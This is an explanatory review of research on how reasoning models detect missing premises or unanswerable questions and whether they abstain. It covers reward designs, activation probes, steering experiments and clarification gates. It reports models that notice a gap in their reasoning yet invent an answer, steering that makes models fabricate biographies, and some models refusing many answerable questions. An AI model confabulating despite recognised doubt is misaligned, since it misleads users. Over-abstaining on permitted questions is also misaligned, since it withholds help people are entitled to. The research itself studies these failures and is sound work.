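The test combines Fan and colleagues' problems with history, maths, graduate-level science and medical questions from AbstentionBench. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 45.3% of the incomplete questions and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the gap.

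The DeepSeek model's detection rate was 26.7 percentage points higher than its abstention rate, and Qwen's was 31.8 points higher. Missing the problem was more common than noticing it and answering anyway, since the DeepSeek model detected nothing wrong in 54.7% of questions and Qwen in 47.1%. Both models would therefore have answered about half of these unanswerable questions even if they had abstained whenever they noticed a problem.

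### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues' method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, makes the model judge whether a problem can be answered before trying to solve it. The reasoning trace must open with a marked block in three parts. The model first lists what is given and what must be found (the "contextual audit"), then checks whether the given facts are enough (the "integrity check"), and finally concludes that the problem is "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it is answerable, the model solves it as usual. If not, the model must end the trace immediately and explain to the user why it can't answer.

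In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the model is asked how many slices are left. The integrity check finds that the problem never gives the total number of slices, so the fractions can't be converted into slices, and the model stops. Without the check, it could easily have continued. A pizza with 12 slices would leave 3, which looks like a good answer, but one with 24 would leave 8.

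The block is a gate, though not a deterministic one, because the model writes the verdict itself.

Training has two stages. In a supervised warm-up, the model imitates 1,091 worked examples in the new format. GPT-5.2 wrote these after Gu and colleagues had told it whether each problem was answerable and, where there was one, the correct answer. The warm-up alone made Qwen far too cautious, and it then answered only 76.8% of the complete problems. Reinforcement fine-tuning follows, with a score that adds up four rewards:

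- Format: 1 point if the block is present and well formed, and if the trace stops or continues as the conclusion requires.
- Consistency: 1 point if the final answer matches the conclusion, so that the model abstains after "unanswerable" and answers after "answerable".
- Task: 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete problem. The model gets this reward only if it has earned the other two.
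- Length: between −0.1 and 0.1, for failed responses only. If the model should have abstained, shorter failures score higher. If it should have solved the problem, longer failures do.

Leaving out the small length reward, the totals for well-formed responses are as follows.

| Problem | Conclusion in the block | Final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
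| Incomplete | Answerable | Invents a value | 2 |
| Complete | Answerable | Right | 3 |
| Complete | Answerable | Wrong | 2 |
| Complete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

These totals imply a threshold for abstaining. Let *u* be the probability that the problem is incomplete, and let *a* be the model's chance of solving it if it is complete. Abstaining earns 3*u* + (1 − *u*) on average, and answering earns 2 + (1 − *u*)*a*. Abstaining is better when

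*u* > (1 + *a*)/(2 + *a*).

A model that solves 90% of complete problems should therefore abstain only if it is at least 66% sure that a fact is missing. As with Abstain-R1, a wrong guess on a complete problem scores higher than abstaining.

The judge that scores the task reward also counts a formula with variables as an answer, not an abstention. A model that replied "nine times the length of one sprint" would therefore lose the point, even though it had made nothing up.

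### Gains and costs

Gu and colleagues compared Judge-Then-Solve with two simpler methods. Plain reinforcement learning used the same data and the task reward but no block. The prompting method involved no training and only told the model to check first that it had all the necessary information, and to say so if it didn't. All figures are percentages of incomplete problems, except "acts on it", which is the percentage of abstentions among the problems where the model detected the gap.

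| Method | DeepSeek: detects | DeepSeek: abstains | DeepSeek: acts on it | Qwen: detects | Qwen: abstains | Qwen: acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Prompting | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

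(For Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, the paper's running text gives a detection rate of 77.8% instead of 69.4%. With that figure the model would act on 82% of its detections, not 92%, and the remaining gap would be 14 points instead of 6.)

Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminates the gap between detecting and abstaining in both models, partly because the format leaves little room to write "unanswerable" and then answer. The detection results are more informative. Detection almost doubled in the DeepSeek model, but in Qwen it ended up at the same level as with the prompt alone. Qwen still failed to notice the missing premise in 27% of the incomplete problems, and a rule about what to do after noticing can't help with those.

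The effect of the block itself also depends on the model. Gu and colleagues trained a version with a warm-up and the length reward but no block. The DeepSeek model then abstained on 61.1% of incomplete problems, 27 percentage points lower than with the block, while Qwen abstained on 69.2%, only 3 points lower.

Responses to incomplete problems also became much shorter, falling from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350 in both models.

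On complete problems, correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. The real drop is probably larger, because these percentages seem to leave out the problems on which the model abstained. Gu and colleagues say they excluded abstentions before marking answers, and they report 89.0% correct for the warm-up version of Qwen even though it answered only 76.8% of the problems. After full training, the DeepSeek model answered 92.4% of complete problems and Qwen 94.7%. If the accuracy figures cover only the answered problems, the share of all complete problems solved fell to about 80% for the DeepSeek model and 88% for Qwen.

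Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often users leave something out. On the same reading, the DeepSeek model still solves about 89% of complete problems with prompting, and Qwen about 93%. If every mistake counts equally, Judge-Then-Solve handles more problems properly than the prompt once about 19% of problems are incomplete for the DeepSeek model, or 40% for Qwen. Those thresholds would be lower in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than a needless abstention. For homework help with Qwen, the prompt may well be the better choice.

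There is little sign that learning to abstain damages mathematical ability. After plain reinforcement learning on the same mixture of problems, both models did about as well as before on 450 hard competition problems with eight attempts at each. Qwen solved 86.9%, up from 86.4%, and the DeepSeek model 77.8%, up from 76.7%. Gu and colleagues didn't report this test for Judge-Then-Solve. They also trained each version only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

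Their measurements also suggest that a model's own confidence can be a poor safeguard. They gave the models a geometry question about three points and a circle that doesn't say how the points are chosen. The original model assumed a standard set-up and calculated an answer, and its uncertainty about the next word averaged 0.26 nats (0 means the next word is certain). The version with Judge-Then-Solve abstained and averaged 0.67 nats, with the uncertainty concentrated on words about how the points are chosen and how to measure distance. A filter based on confidence would have favoured the original model's answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a long calculation contains many more predictable tokens than a short abstention.

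### Recognition or passing hesitation

All of this assumes that doubt in a reasoning trace means the model noticed the missing premise. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "maybe", so a judge who checks dozens of steps for doubt may find some in any trace. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 54 steps per incomplete GSM8K problem. If the judge wrongly flagged each step with a 5% probability, 94% of responses would contain at least one flag, close to the 95.5% that Fan and colleagues report.

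Their other figure makes chance an unlikely explanation. Random flags at that rate would first appear around the sixteenth step on average, but DeepSeek-R1's first doubt came around the second. However, a model might also start every solution by checking whether it has enough information. Ruling that out requires data on complete problems as well, and Fan and colleagues' suspicion rates cover only incomplete ones.

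*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) shows how much this comparison can change the conclusions about ambiguous questions. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have marked which questions are ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has more than one reading because the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014 had different leads. Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer each question and, separately, to say whether it was ambiguous.

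Most models called 55 to 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked to judge them, but they almost always just answered when asked to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of ambiguous questions, while GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3%. Adding Wikipedia passages on the topic lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages also lowered the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o judged ambiguous from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models take relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer. That is worrying for systems that answer from search results, because which meaning the user intended can't be determined from the passages.

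The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, however.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 |

Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Its 69.7% detection rate reflects a tendency to label questions "ambiguous", not recognition that it failed to act on. The best models did recognise some ambiguity, but less than their detection rates suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

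Reasoning traces for maths problems do better in the same comparison. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that models use far more often when a problem is faulty. A simple program counts these phrases as the model writes and, every 250 tokens, divides the count by the number of tokens so far. The program stops the reasoning if the result is above a limit.

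To set the limit, Xie and colleagues ran each model on complete problems only. They recorded the highest density of doubt each response reached at any check, then set the limit so that about 95% of responses stayed below it. If new problems resemble the ones used to set the limit, the program will interrupt at most 5% of the complete ones. This step doesn't require examples of faulty problems, which is useful because nobody can foresee every way a user might leave something out.

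They tested twelve reasoning models on four sets of maths problems. The program interrupted between 2.6% and 5.5% of the complete problems and between 49% and 75% of the faulty ones. Without the program, the same models abstained on at most 9% of the faulty problems in any set. On the set where the program caught only 49%, many responses ended before its first check at 250 tokens, which explains much of the shortfall.

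Repeated phrases about missing details in a reasoning trace are good evidence that the problem is faulty. A single "maybe" means little, since complete problems produce some too. Response length is a less reliable sign. In one set, a rule that cut off unusually long responses interrupted the answers to 20.7% of the complete problems.

Xie and colleagues' counter is a deterministic gate that works even when the developer cannot see the model's internals. But it detects only doubts that the model puts into words, and it only ends the reasoning. The developer still has to decide whether the system should then abstain or ask the user a question.

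Li and Gu (2026) applied a stricter test in *AbstentionOPSD*. Their judge saw the question and the reasoning trace but not the final answer, and counted a detection only if the model explicitly identified a missing fact, an ambiguity or a contradiction in the trace. Hesitation alone didn't count. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B identified the fault in nearly four out of five of 404 unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of the questions where it had done so.

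One of Li and Gu's examples is a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. Li and Gu trained a model further on this one problem, without telling it that the problem had no answer. They used two copies of the model. The first was given only the problem and wrote attempts at it. The second stayed fixed and was also given a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information allowed and otherwise to abstain. At each token, training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, so the first copy learned to behave as if it had been given the instruction.

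After ten rounds of 32 attempts each, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%. When it had diagnosed a fault, it gave an unsupported answer 4.5% of the time, down from 42.7%. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, abstention stayed at 45.8%, so the missing fact caused the change.

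Abstention also rose on history and graduate-level science questions. One problem could hardly have taught the model to find the gaps in those, so it must already have been able to find many of them. But not all of the gain came from acting on diagnoses that it used to ignore. The model ended up abstaining on more questions than it had originally diagnosed, so it also began to write down faults that it had not mentioned before.

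Detection in these traces therefore seems to be mostly real, at least for maths and similar questions, but how often it happens is unsettled. Li and Gu report a rate of nearly 80%, while Gu and colleagues found 45 to 53% with different models and a test that included medical cases. The more common type of failure also differs. In Li and Gu's results, Qwen3-4B noticed the fault but answered anyway on roughly 34 of every 100 unanswerable questions, and missed the fault on about 20. In Gu and colleagues' results, missing the fault was more common.

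### Stopping at the first sign of a gap

If a model usually finds the gap early, rewarding it for stopping there is a natural remedy. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They also analysed the responses of 83 people to similar questions. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

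Their reward for a response is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of sentences in the trace and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model finds the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by putting off the discovery until sentence 38 of 40, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that training shortened the traces and didn't delay the discovery.

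Training four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on data with about 60% unanswerable questions improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made reasoning 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A cruder reward that penalised every token above a minimum shortened the reasoning far more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Rewarding only the right outcome, without a length term, also improved abstention, with a loss of about 2 points. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore seems to come from rewarding it on unanswerable questions, as in the experiments on the hallucination tax. The length term adds efficiency, cutting the average trace on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 591, compared with 1,170 under the outcome reward alone.

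### Asking instead of giving up

These methods mostly teach a model to stop, but a user who forgot to type the sprint length would rather get a question or a formula than a refusal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds that preference into the reward for incomplete problems.

| Response to an incomplete problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
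| Gives a formula in terms of the missing fact | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| Answers on a stated assumption | −0.3 |
| Answers with an invented value and no warning | −1.0 |

Under this scheme, "nine times the length of one sprint" is a good response, but Gu and colleagues' judge would have given it no credit. The penalty for a stated assumption is harder to defend, because the user can correct an assumption they can see. An answer that states its assumption scores above one that doesn't, but below a bare "I don't know".

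About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. Tong and colleagues tested the models on 274 other incomplete problems and averaged scores for the same five kinds of response. Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning. Training only on complete problems lowered the score to 8.7, another case of the hallucination tax. Training that rewarded "I don't know" raised it to 48.7, and the graded reward raised it to 51.7. The graded reward also preserved more accuracy on the ordinary school problems in GSM8K. The model got 91.5% of them right, compared with 88.0% after the "I don't know" training and 93.9% after training only on complete problems.

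The 3-point advantage over "I don't know" training is small, especially as the test scores responses on the same scale as the training. Abstention appeared early in training, while questions and formulas became common only later. No user replied to the questions, so the experiment measures whether a model asks, not whether it asks for something the user can supply or uses the reply well.

### Newer models

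Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 abstain far more readily when a test offers that option. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, models can answer any question with "insufficient evidence". On the 12 questions for which that is correct, GPT-6 Astra chose it in all 36 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

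High abstention rates can again hide a poor ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On answerable questions about recognizing things in the images, GPT-6 Astra still chose "insufficient evidence" 38.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Another test, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 points on average. The model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct option was there, and on about 74% when it wasn't. This test is harder than one with a deleted premise, because a model has to know the science to see that the correct option is gone, while anyone who reads the sprint problem can see that the length is missing.

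## What a model's internal states reveal about a gap

A reasoning trace shows only the doubts that a model writes down. A model that invents a sprint length without comment may have no internal sign that the length is missing, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer. To find out which, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

### A default that familiar names switch off

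Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to one recognizable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

When a user asks a question, a group of features that is on by default pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. The name Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar names and known answers. These suppress the default features, and the model correctly answers that Jordan plays basketball. The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, so the default features stay on and it declines to name a sport.

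To test whether these features cause the behaviour, the researchers changed them while the model was running. The model invented a sport for Batkin, such as chess, when they switched on the known-answer features, and it sometimes gave an uncertain reply about Jordan when they suppressed those features.

The default can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. These features respond to how familiar a name is, so a familiar name can switch off the default even when the model lacks the particular fact requested. The model then makes up something plausible.

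This explanation is incomplete. Switching on the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Anthropic also concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Steering other models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan", and another to unknown names such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker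 in the larger models.

The same approach works on a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, averaged the model's activations for well-known Polish athletes and subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing the activations towards the "unfamiliar" end of this difference raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way lowered refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies for them. Random pushes of the same size produced no refusals, only garbled text. The experiment was small, with 42 names in each group, and Brzezinka calculated and tested the direction on the same names.

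Pushing a model's activations toward refusal may change only how a reply begins. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used such a push to make every tested reply from Qwen3-1.7B open like a refusal. Only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to write the same opening words, without changing its activations, gave the same proportion. The opposite push turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so that push doesn't seem to alter what the model has learned.

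### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

Researchers often measure such signals with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. They usually report its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that detects unanswerable questions, this is the probability that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. Suppose two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score answerable questions higher.

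In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for factual errors. They asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 statements, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error depends heavily on the name, because Obama has strong links with Chicago. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston, the error depends little on the name.

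Probes distinguished errors like Portland from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69 for errors like Chicago. Training the model to decline had similar limits. After training on 1,000 errors like Portland, the model declined to answer 82% of new cases of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. After the same training on errors like Chicago, it declined to answer only 33% of new cases of that type.

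Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Their test is slightly circular, because they sorted the errors by an internal measure and then tried to detect them from internal measures. But they also disturbed other parts of the computation and found that errors like Chicago arise in much the same way as correct answers.

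This matters most for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of responses were errors like the Chicago one, which probes detect poorly, and 34% were errors like the Portland one. The poorly detected type therefore made up nearly three in ten errors about these subjects. The invented Karpathy paper looks like an error of this type.

Even a clear internal signal may not affect what a model does. Brzezinka trained probes to tell real Polish people and places from invented ones, and they reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in four models. Three of the models, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, never declined in 1,600 answers each. Part of the signal may be that invented names look odd, since a classifier given only their spelling reached 0.79. The fourth model, Gemma 4 12B, declined 52 to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities. It seems to have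 learned to be especially cautious about biographies, in addition to any ability to recognize what is familiar.

### Reading a missing premise from the activations

Familiarity with the subject doesn't help in the sprint problem, because the fact is missing from the request itself. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal sign of such gaps in five reasoning models. They trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable maths problems from SUM and averaged each probe's estimates over the reasoning so far. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most classified over 80% of problems correctly by the end.

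They also interrupted traces that hadn't led the model to abstain and asked it why the problem was unanswerable. Its explanations were often right. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the fault but don't act on it, which is the detection-to-abstention gap.

That conclusion may be too strong. Asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it can't be answered. And by the end of a trace, the model may have written several sentences about the missing fact, so the probe could be detecting doubts that are already in the text.

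The probe was still useful. Liu and colleagues ran it after each segment of reasoning. When its estimate passed a threshold, they inserted a reminder that the problem might lack information and that the model must not guess, and they let the model end its reasoning early. The table shows percentages on SUM without and with this method.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
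|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

Much of the improvement came from the reminder. Ending the reasoning early without it raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate only to 26.1%, and the model invented answers more often than before. The probe also helped. Liu and colleagues tested an alternative in which they repeatedly asked the model for its answer and inserted the reminder as soon as it replied "I don't know". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then abstained on 41.6% of unanswerable problems, compared with 73.9% when the probe triggered the reminder. The activations therefore seem to give some warning of a gap before the model says it doesn't know.

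### Whether a probe works on other questions

A probe that works only on problems like its training examples may have learned a quirk of the dataset. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets. SUM and UMWP contain maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair questions with passages that may lack the answer. SelfAware and KUQ contain questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

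They gave the model each question once, without letting it reply, and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

probability of being unanswerable = 1/(1 + e^−(**w** · **x** + *b*)).

Here **x** is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset, froze its weights and tested it on another.

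Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Probes trained on one maths set and tested on the other reached 0.77 to 0.97, and the passage sets gave 0.77 to 0.90. Word choice doesn't explain these results. Each MuSiQue question appears twice, once with the paragraph it needs and once with a similar paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. A classifier based only on word counts scored 0.48 on this set, about the same as guessing.

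Transfer between maths and passages was much less stable. With one choice of layer, the AUROC for transfer between the maths sets and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues added two datasets and chose the best layer again, the lowest value fell to 0.38.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Probes trained on SelfAware separated its answerable and unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.995. The same probes scored 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which is close to chance. This could mean that models represent a question nobody knows the answer to differently from a problem that leaves out a needed fact.

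Word counts alone give an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware, because its compilers took the answerable questions from quiz collections and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere. A probe can therefore score well by recognizing the style of a philosophical question, which doesn't help with maths. KUQ has the same weakness, so high scores on both sets are only weak evidence that a probe detects missing facts.

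Kamiński and colleagues therefore removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, then retrained the probes. SelfAware's questions remained separable, at 0.81 to 0.92, so the activations contain more than the word cues. In three of the six models, the SelfAware probe now worked on SUM too, at 0.77 to 0.80, but in the other three it stayed between 0.53 and 0.63.

The evidence from the geometry of the activations is also mixed. In all six models, the direction for "nobody knows" was initially further from the directions for maths and passages than those two were from each other. After Kamiński and colleagues rescaled the activations to even out their natural variation, no model showed a clear difference. They leave the question open, and I think that is right. Settling it would take a dataset whose answerable and unanswerable questions are worded alike.

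### Conversations that supply one fact at a time

Users often give the details of a request over several messages, so a missing fact may arrive later. Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark of 423 such conversations, covering school maths, short Python programs and sentences written from data. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives a quarter away and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her earnings ($108). The user reveals one fact per message, in random order. The benchmark labels 1,661 points in the conversations by whether the user has supplied enough information yet. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user has done so before the last message, so a model can't just wait for the end.

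Eight of the researchers checked the conversations by hand. They found that the original labels sometimes treated a redundant detail as necessary, and they corrected or removed the faulty items.

Probes trained on single questions did not work reliably in multi-turn conversations. At the layers where they normally work best, their AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. In 74 to 98% of conversations they classified the information as sufficient too early, typically by one to two turns, so an assistant that relied on them would stop asking questions too soon.

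Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but so did a formula based only on how far through the conversation each message came. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only messages with the same turn number, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86. A word-count classifier using only the user's messages scored 0.79, so the activations provided little information beyond the text.

### A gate driven by the probe

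Kamiński and colleagues then required the model to ask a clarifying question whenever the probe trained on conversations estimated at least a 50% chance that information was missing. A simulated user replied with whichever of the remaining facts answered the question.

In the muffin conversation, the user first mentions the six trays. The probe's estimate is 0.995, so the model asks how many muffins each tray holds. The estimate is then 0.79, and the model asks for the price. After the user gives the price, the estimate drops to 0.35 although the donation is still missing, and the model wrongly answers $144. The user then mentions the donation, and the model corrects the answer to $108.

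The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Restating all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Gate driven by the probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
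| Gate given the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Gate that asks at random, equally often | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate that asks until no facts remain | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

The probe's timing was far better than chance, and its success rate was within 8 percentage points of the rate for the gate that had the true labels. But it clearly beat ordinary generation in only two of the four models and was worse in Qwen3.5-9B. Simply restating the user's messages did better in every model, although the difference was tiny in Ministral.

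Better detection would have helped little, since Qwen3.5-9B did no better with perfect labels than with ordinary generation. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining problem to how models use clarifications. In 62 to 77% of conversations that used the probe's gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer.

The benchmark probably understates the value of detecting missing facts, however. A premature answer had almost no consequences, because the user went on to supply the missing facts and the model could correct itself, as with the muffins. An assistant that had already bought a plane ticket could not correct its mistake that way.

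A one-line instruction to abstain also beat the gate on single questions, by 5 to 9 points, though the gate made all four models abstain more appropriately than ordinary generation did. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks questions within a dataset, but a gate also needs a threshold that works on new datasets. For each type of question, Kamiński and colleagues used a probe trained on the other types. In two models they analysed closely, the gate blocked 94 to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions, though half of each set was unanswerable.

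### What a readable signal proves

When a probe succeeds on new questions, a weighted sum of the model's activations can predict whether a fact is missing. But the people who trained the probe supplied the labels and chose the weights, so the model may not use that sum and may compute its answer from other activations. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

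The prediction may not reflect the model's own knowledge. Kazei compared probes with classifiers given only the question's words, length, topic and similar details. The probe was at most 3 percentage points better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, a difference within the noise. Its advantage at predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The activations apparently contained more information about what these models were about to do than about whether they would be right.

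To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The experiments on familiar names did this, although they made unusually large changes to the signal. Kamiński and colleagues didn't, and they describe their results as correlational. Liu and colleagues did intervene, but by adding a written reminder. Their results show that a model will often abstain if it gets a warning at the right moment, but not that the signal measured by their probe normally affects whether the model abstains.

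The evidence that models use an internal signal is good for unfamiliar names but weak for missing premises. For errors about familiar subjects, such as Obama's birthplace, models may have little signal to use.

### Training models to report what they know

A model could also learn to report its own knowledge, without an external probe. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. Models earned one point for a right answer and another for accurately reporting whether they knew it. A model therefore couldn't gain an advantage over one that answered correctly by deliberately giving wrong answers and saying it didn't know.

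They trained the model with an *evolution strategy*. At each step, they made many copies of the model with small random changes to its parameters, scored every copy, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well.

To measure the result, they compared how often a model said "yes, I know" about questions it got right (the hit rate) and about questions it got wrong (the false alarm rate):

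*d′* = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate).

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model gets no credit for saying "yes" to everything or at random. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, a *d′* of 0.29. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%, a *d′* of 1.02. Four other small models started between 0.04 and 0.64 and rose to about 0.9. That is similar to GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), which had no such training but answered far more of the questions correctly.

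The habit carried over to a prompt that wasn't used in training and that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5 3B either answered correctly or abstained appropriately on 78.1% of questions, up from 59.9%. But it also abstained on some questions it could have answered. It got 40.9% right under this prompt, compared with 51.2% when it had to answer.

To test whether the models had only learned to say "yes" to famous names, Park and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it to report its knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Fame can't explain that gain, but familiarity might, since the model had seen half of the questions before and could have said "yes" to the ones it recognized.

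All of this training used short factual questions, where the only possible gap is in what the model has learned. Park and colleagues point out that judging whether it can complete a task with many steps or external tools is a different skill, which their experiments didn't test.

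## Requests that refer to a missing file or an unavailable tool

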